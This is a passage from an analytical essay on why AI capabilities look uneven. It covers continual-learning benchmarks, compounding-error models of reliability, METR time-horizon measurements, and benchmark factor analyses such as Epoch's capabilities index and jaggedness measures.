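Some people expect ordinary improvements to solve most of the problem. The essay *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make learning on the job quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It points out that laboratories already train models to write good summaries for later sessions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues that agents can learn on the job using notes, without constant changes to their parameters, if they get better at managing the notes. It acknowledges that current agents do not reliably improve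 over long deployments.

In a reply to Patel's essay, a contributor to the scenario *AI 2027* suggested that developers could also train models further on records of real work, every week at first and eventually every day. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people at work also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both.

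Several studies in 2026 measured how well the substitutes work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of tasks in which experience should help. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names, and it scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory searches. An agent that remembers that "vrf" means "verified" doesn't have to look it up again. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

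The study measures learning as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts each task afresh and 55 when it keeps its experience gains 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and a dedicated memory system called ACE gained 8.6% at the highest cost of any system. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback. This supports Sutskever's version, because those agents had the experience and still drew the wrong conclusions from it.

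*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping experience in the context with training the model on it. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through sequences of 21 to 44 related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one project, and was scored on each task before it could learn from that task.

| What carried over from earlier tasks | Average success rate |
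|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changes to the parameters, from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The last difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but reinforcement learning improved the average for all four ways of choosing which attempts to keep. With past attempts in its context, the model stopped looking up information it already had, which saved time, but on database tasks it often stopped testing its answers too. Reinforcement learning restored much of the testing. The training changed only a small set of added parameters, so a developer could in principle keep a separate set for each client.

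Written lessons can also help a much stronger model. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), agents attempted 97 customer-service tasks for a bank four times each. After a failure, the agent saw the correct actions and wrote itself a rule for that situation. Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate was 39.7% with the rules and 24.8% without them. However, the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The tasks were also the same each time, while real customers' requests vary more, so a rule could simply record the answer.

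*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a real job. It has 120 series of five linked assignments, covering 89 professional roles. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Agents can keep notes, but their parameters stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. Feedback and a second try after a failure raised the typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

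Those results are about what one would expect from an agent that never improves. If it had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, it would complete 0.75^5, or 24%, of the series and pass 46% of all assignments. Later assignments may be harder, though, so an agent could be learning somewhat even if its pass rate stayed steady.

Notes and long contexts clearly help over a few dozen tasks, but none of these studies lasted nearly as long as six months with one client. Methods for writing experience into the parameters are at an earlier stage. MIT's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes one called SEAL, in which a model writes its own study material from new information and then trains on it. Researchers writing for NVIDIA reported promising results from a method that trains a model on its context as it reads, but they tested it only on models with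 three billion parameters.

### Failures on short tasks

Greenblatt had another objection to Patel's argument. In mid-2025, agents working alone did worse than people even on software tasks that took a person three hours, which is too little time to learn much on the job. He thought the agents were usually just confused or bad at acting as agents.

The same objection is stronger for pictures. People can trace a tangled rope they have never seen in about half a minute, so Patel's version, in which models lack months of experience with an employer, cannot explain why they fail at it. His version works better as an explanation of why capable models make poor long-term employees than of why they fail at simple tasks. Sutskever's version can explain the rope failure, because a model that generalised as well as people do might trace the rope without special training.

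## Fourth explanation: dependable performance takes longer to reach than occasional success

A model that is improving at a task will normally succeed half the time before it succeeds 99 times in 100. Succeeding half the time is enough to attract notice in mathematics, where one valid proof is enough, but not to be useful in office work, where an employer needs the invoices to be right every month. Steady improvement alone could therefore produce famous proofs years before dependable assistants. Unlike explanations based on a missing ingredient, such as memory or better training data, this one doesn't require that models lacked anything specific.

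### How small errors add up

Dependable performance takes longer to reach on long tasks. If a task has n steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of success is p^n. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
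|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish the 100-step job half the time, the model can make at most about one mistake in every 145 steps, and to finish it 99% of the time, at most about one in 10,000. Its error rate has to fall by a factor of 69 to get from the first level to the second, and during that progress an onlooker would see only a model that can do the job but sometimes gets it wrong.

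A model is much more likely to finish a long task if something catches its mistakes. A model with 90% accuracy per step has about one chance in 38,000 of getting 100 steps right in a row. If a checker detects every error and the model gets up to three tries at each step, its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes the task about 90% of the time. In mathematics, Lean can do this checking, which is one reason Claude could help to produce 17 million valid lines while being far from accurate enough to write them all without a mistake. An agent that emails the wrong client usually isn't told about the error.

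### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by using the time a person would need. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

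where T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the equation for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do a day's work does not mean being able to do two days' work.

The horizon for a success rate q is T50 × ln q / ln 0.5. The table shows the horizons for an agent whose T50 is 12 hours and how long each stricter horizon would take to reach 12 hours. It gives this delay for both the seven-month doubling time that Ord used and the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026 for models released since 2023.

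| Success rate | Predicted horizon | Doublings behind | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 131 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | none | none |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2.7 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 6.1 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 9.4 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |

The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. If an employer needs 99% reliability, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks requiring a day and a half of work is dependable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

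Ord found that this one-number model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own two-number curve. The fit suggested that agents failed at long tasks mainly because those tasks offered more chances to go wrong, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

### Ord's model and METR's measurements

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's model predicts that they would be about three times shorter. Later language models have also shown a wider gap than Ord's model predicts.

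| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 0.17 |

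The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running post on the forum LessWrong. Both sets of figures use METR's older set of tasks. The Opus figures include METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

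On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should complete nearly four-hour tasks 80% of the time, but Opus 4.6 reached that success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Part of this shortfall probably comes from errors in measuring how long tasks take. METR estimates that four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If a person finishes in 20 minutes a task that would take most people an hour, an agent that fails it seems to have failed an easy task, which lowers its estimated 80% horizon. Errors in the other direction make some long tasks look longer than they are, which inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. METR's adjustment for both errors, in the last row, closes some of the gap, but METR describes it as very uncertain.

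A few failures on easy tasks also have a surprisingly large effect. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, as expected, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's formula puts success on very short tasks near 100%, so a failure on one of them makes the whole fitted curve shallower. This lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% horizon, the headline measure, so an occasional mistake on an easy task can make a model look more capable.

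Another problem is that human time may not reflect how many chances to fail a task contains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. By contrast, Ord's model predicts that an agent that succeeds at 90% of three-minute tasks should succeed at only 35% of 30-minute ones.

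The absolute horizons are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. When METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus had done very well on five public research tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours, the longest METR considers reliable with its current tasks.

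The rate of growth is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

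### Why GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others

GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at these tasks, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

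So "succeeds half the time" is misleading for most of these tasks. GPT-5 always failed a third of them because it lacked something it needed, and trying again did not help. It was unreliable in the ordinary sense only on the third where its results were mixed, and those are the tasks that the fourth explanation describes best.

Compounding errors can still produce such a pattern if tasks differ in how hard their steps are. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks of 100 steps each, and gets 99.99% of the steps right in one and 95% in the other. It will pass the first task 99% of the time and the second 0.6% of the time. In six attempts at each, it would very likely pass the first every time and never pass the second, even though errors compound the same way in both. The results then depend more on the difficulty of the task than on luck.

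Six successes in a row are also weak evidence of dependability, because an agent with a 95% success rate would have a 74% chance of achieving them. GPT-5 may fail one customer in 20 on some of the tasks it "always" solved.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

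S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

where k describes how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, and that number changed little as models improved over the years.

With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon passes 74% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would give 84% and 6%. The new curve therefore predicts more success on long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach. It puts the 99% horizon at about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or ten doublings behind it, compared with six under a constant failure rate. Ord does not rely on that figure either. METR's own curve fits about as well, but its estimate of the 99% horizon differs by a factor of 20, so Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

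Mineault and colleagues found something similar in their work on cognitive dark matter, the mental functions that leave little trace in training data. They compared the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which is lower when success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as a constant failure rate predicts, and about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos. Across those later models, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from four minutes to 16 hours, but the shape of the success curve changed little. The ratio for people in METR's data is 0.04, so they do comparatively well on very long tasks.

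Mineault and colleagues interpret the human curve as a sign of abilities that models lack: learning during a task, having sudden insights and noticing when a plan isn't working. If they are right, recent models have become more accurate at each step without learning to recover from mistakes as people do. The second explanation, missing training data, would then partly account for the fourth.

However, the human figure is doubtful evidence for this. People in METR's data reached a 50% success rate on tasks about an hour and a half long. A ratio of 0.04 would put their 80% horizon below four minutes, which is hard to believe of skilled professionals. The curve pools people of different abilities, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that pooling alone can produce this shape.

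Pooling tasks has the same effect for agents. If an agent has a half-life of ten hours on tidy tasks and ten minutes on messy ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both, it passes about 74% of ten-minute tasks (99% of the tidy ones and 50% of the messy ones) and about 47% of one-hour tasks (93% and 2%). A constant failure rate that gave 74% at ten minutes would give only 17% at an hour. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall over time in the pooled results because nearly all the one-hour tasks the agent passes are tidy.

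Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is happening.

If the failure rate stays constant during a task, as in Ord's first model, passing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as passing one four-hour task. The horizon at which an agent has an even chance of passing all four attempts should therefore be four times shorter than its ordinary horizon. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data, so agents repeat their successes more often than the model predicts. Under Zhao's assumptions, this points to a failure rate that rises during a task, whereas Ord's revised view is that it falls.

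Another possibility is that long tasks are harder from the start. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by one given number and adds another, then repeats this on the result with the next pair, for a total of 24 or 48 steps. The 24-step problem is the first half of the 48-step one. In the first experiment, an open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48.

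Three further experiments gave the same result. In one, a different model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the problem had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause more of the drop than any other factor Zhao isolated. The drop also appeared in a version where no step depended on the one before, so the spread of early errors was not the only cause.

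These are small models and an artificial task, but the result undermines the simplest form of the explanation. Accuracy per step can fall as the number of steps n grows, rather than staying fixed, so long tasks can be harder than p^n implies. On any of these accounts, dependable success comes later than occasional success, but nobody can say with confidence whether 99% lags by six doublings or ten.

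### Whether reliability follows from ability

If reliability is simply a later stage of the same progress, models that improve at a set of tasks should also become more dependable at them. At Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks, using twelve measures and 15 models released over 24 months.

| Part of reliability | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
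| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when a tool fails, when data arrives in a different format and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and how accurate it is overall |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do |

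Accuracy rose over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Models from different companies had similar scores, so the problem does not seem to come from one developer's methods.

This seems to count against the fourth explanation. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow about 48-fold in 24 months. On Ord's first model, an agent that passed a task half the time at the start would pass it more than 98% of the time at the end, and would also be very consistent. The comparison is loose, since METR's software tasks may have improved faster than the tasks in the Princeton study and the 15 models were not all the strongest of their time. Still, a small gain over two years is far less than that calculation predicts. RLVR might contribute to the delay, because a model trained this way learns little from tasks it nearly always passes.

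But some of the twelve measures test the explanation poorly. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. As it improves from never passing a task to passing it half the time, its score drops to zero, then rises back to 1 as it becomes dependable. A model that keeps acquiring new abilities will always have some tasks that it passes only some of the time, so its average consistency can stay flat even while it improves on every task. Agents also score lower if they reach the right result by a different route each time, which might matter to an auditor but would not matter to many customers.

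The confidence measure has the opposite bias. Its score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports complete confidence gets 0.6 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.9 if it is right 90% of the time. Rising accuracy should therefore have lifted this part of the score even if no agent had learned to judge its own chances of success better.

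The robustness measures are fairer because they compare each agent with its own normal success rate. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75, as does one that falls from 40% to 30%. Compounding errors explain little of this drop, since the reworded task has the same number of steps.

### Easy questions over sixteen attempts

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions, has no long tasks. Each of its 544 prompts needs a single answer, so a mistake has little chance to spread. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. In every family of four related questions, these models could find the right answer to each question within four attempts. Yet they got all sixteen attempts right in only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

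The top models could therefore answer every question but did not do so every time, as the fourth explanation predicts. Comparing stronger with weaker models also supports this explanation. All 12 representative models scored at least 98.5% when one success in four attempts was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when all four attempts had to succeed. Models that score almost the same when only one success is needed can differ widely in dependability, and the leading models are much more dependable than the weaker ones.

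However, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. If dependability simply took time, we would expect the remaining mistakes on questions this easy to be of many kinds. A cluster in one area suggests a particular weakness. The second explanation, that models have little to learn from about how people look at things, explains the mistakes about mugs and neon signs better than the arithmetic of repeated attempts does.

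The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are because it focuses on known weak spots. A question could qualify because one of five models got it wrong once in four attempts, and another model will typically get such a question right most of the time but not always. The exam works well for finding inconsistency and ranking models by it, but models would be less inconsistent on an ordinary set of easy questions.

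### Why the 80% trend and the consistency scores disagree

METR's main evidence that reliability keeps pace is that its 80% and 50% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In its original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, people who find agents unreliable at a task today can expect later agents to do it dependably. However, Rabanser and colleagues found no such steady progress in their scores.

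The two findings are compatible because an 80% horizon is an average over tasks. An agent that always solves the same four out of five one-hour tasks and never solves the fifth has the same 80% horizon as an agent with an 80% chance of solving each one, although only the first is consistent. A rising 80% horizon is good evidence that agents can do more, but it doesn't measure how consistent they are.

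Equal doubling times also keep the ratio between the horizons the same, so an agent's dependable range never catches up with its occasional range. Users who give agents harder work whenever the agents improve will keep seeing about the same failure rate, even though the agents now fail less often on last year's tasks. This may partly explain why agents still seem unreliable after several years of rapid progress.

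The lag between occasional and dependable success does not explain why performance differs between kinds of work, however. Naam found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were far longer than those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work at Google. Both sides of the comparison use an 80% success rate, so the lag between 50% and 80% cannot produce a gap of that size. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

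METR has begun to include more work of this sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the tests judged none of them useful. The fourth explanation concerns the progress from occasional to dependable success, and on this task the models had not yet succeeded even occasionally.

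## Fifth explanation: progress is general, and comparison with people makes it look uneven

A model that gets better at graduate science questions usually gets better at editing code and playing simple video games too. Supporters of the fifth explanation conclude that models have mostly improved at everything together. They think models could help prove theorems before they could reliably count mugs because the human standard is lower in number theory than in counting.

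### One factor behind many test scores

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 would mean two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

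Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Children who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, and Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology means these correlations between abilities, so having many abilities is not enough to count as general intelligence.

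The usual way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Software finds the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased just by scaling up the weights. This weighted sum is the first component, and the share it explains is its variance divided by the total variance of all the tests. The software then finds a second component that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

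If n tests have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component explains

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance. With 12 tests, that comes to 8% if the tests are unrelated and 54% if r is 0.5.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and close together: 0.30 for graduate science questions, 0.29 for editing code, 0.28 for competition mathematics and 0.27 for video games.

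Epoch gives no percentage for the second component and calls it "borderline significant", since it was barely larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at office tasks and operating a computer but comparatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise. Many models had no scores on some of the tests, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

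### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also combines benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it draws on 41 benchmarks. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

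Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Software estimates all three from the scores alone, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The faster progress since 2024 shows up in an index that covers much more than mathematics, although mathematics and code make up a good part of it. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning had gained 6.

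A steady rise in a model's overall capability can still look uneven across benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (writing machine-learning code for unusual problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles on coloured grids), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that scores 50% on both and then gains 14 points in overall capability should reach about 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI. Anyone who saw only the benchmark scores might think the model had learned puzzles much faster than coding.

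The index cannot show whether models have progressed faster in some fields than in others. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

### How equal progress produces an uneven order

Suppose a model starts at a quarter of human level in writing proofs and a sixty-fourth of human level in following a tangled rope by eye, and that both skills double every year.

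| Year | Proofs, relative to people | Ropes, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |

The model matches people at proofs after two years and at ropes after six. In between, it looks lopsided. By year four, it is four times as good as people at proofs and a quarter as good at ropes. But relative to people, it is 16 times better at proofs than at ropes throughout. It therefore needs four more doublings to match people at ropes after it has matched them at proofs. That takes four years with both skills doubling every year, and would take two if they doubled every six months.

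The example shows that skills can reach human level at different times even if they improve at the same rate. It does not explain why the skills start where they do, though supporters can cite Moravec's paradox and the long evolution of human sight. It also assumes that skill can be measured in units that can double. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has such units. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. In different units, the two skills in the example could appear to grow at different rates.

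### People on the same scale as models

If models improve along one dimension and only the comparison with people is uneven, a single index should fit models well but not models and people together. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tests this by adding nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index of ability can't produce both orders of difficulty. The Lab therefore gave each person or model four ability scores, which predicted held-out results much better. By late August 2026, the best models stood as follows:

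| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, hard mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older quizzes | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

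Models' lead over people in science partly reflects how specialised people are. On one chemistry test, experts averaged 43% and the best model scored 81%. The Lab attributes this gap more to the model's breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.

These results support the idea that models resemble one another more than they resemble people, but only 6% of the possible scores exist. Most runs agreed only after the Lab built in assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average adult on fluid intelligence.

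### Two ways to measure unevenness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and define it by comparison with people. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap the result, for example at plus or minus 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the measure. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped results across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task scores zero, as does one that is equally far behind them on every task.

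In the worked example, people averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME mathematics exam, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| | AIME | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |

Gemini became smoother because it improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics, where it had little room left to improve. Perfect scores on both tests would give +2.50 and +1.57, and an index of about 0.47, so any model that approaches full marks on this pair will look smoother whether or not its abilities have evened out. The two tests also compare models with different groups of people. Only strong students qualify for the AIME, and a comparison with average adults would make Gemini's mathematics look far more superhuman.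 Morris and colleagues offer the numbers to illustrate the method, which assumes that neither people nor models use tools.

The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, leaves people's abilities out of the definition. In this model, tasks lie along a line, and the right answer drifts at random from each task to the next. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible estimate in between. If a task lies at distance u from the nearest known point on one side and v on the other, the expected squared error is

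uv / (u + v)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Gans also assumes that users cannot see where the gaps are.

Users then run into more errors than an average over gaps suggests. Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between a safe two metres and a dangerous eight. The average span is five metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports would cut the spans to one and four metres and make the bridge safer, but 80% of the walk would still be on the longer spans.

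In Gans's model, general progress therefore reduces errors everywhere without making the AI's performance more even. This agrees with the fifth explanation that progress is general, but not that comparison with people makes it look uneven, because the unevenness in the model would exist without any comparison. The model doesn't explain why the gaps fall at coffee mugs rather than number theory, since it places the known points at random.

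### Predicting which questions a model will fail

Users would benefit from knowing where the gaps are. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict a model's success on individual questions from what each question demands (*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, *Nature*, 2026).

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Levels run from 0 to 5 and above, and roughly a tenth as many people can answer a question at each level as at the level below. About one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and about one in 10,000 at level 5. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding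 other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers. Fifteen models then answered the questions, and success fell smoothly as demands rose. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

This can explain scores that otherwise look contradictory. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on a set of school maths problems, 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard halves of an Olympiad set, and 59.1% on GPQA. People describe all four as tests of reasoning. The hard Olympiad problems require reasoning near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, whereas GPQA requires less reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge, which a small model lacks.

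Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor that uses only the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% on unseen tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks, where the predicted probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average.

Many failures that seem arbitrary therefore follow from demands that people meet too easily to notice. For example, a test of medical calculation depended mostly on finding the right details in a long patient record. But on a new benchmark the predictor still ordered a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Zhou and colleagues say some of this will never be predictable, because models guess, remember test questions, and give answers that vary at random and with the wording of the question. The study also covers only text, so it doesn't show whether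 the failures with mugs and ropes follow a similar pattern.

The 18 abilities did not all improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models were better at logic, arithmetic and picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, which suggests that training on reasoning helps with more than mathematics and code.

### One underlying ability or many separate investments

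Scores could rise together even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. Among children aged three to twelve, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at practically everything, and Epoch warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates show higher correlations for this reason.

Epoch's analysis of Claudiness describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not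 become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This could happen in either world, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics, or its other work may have improved mathematics too.

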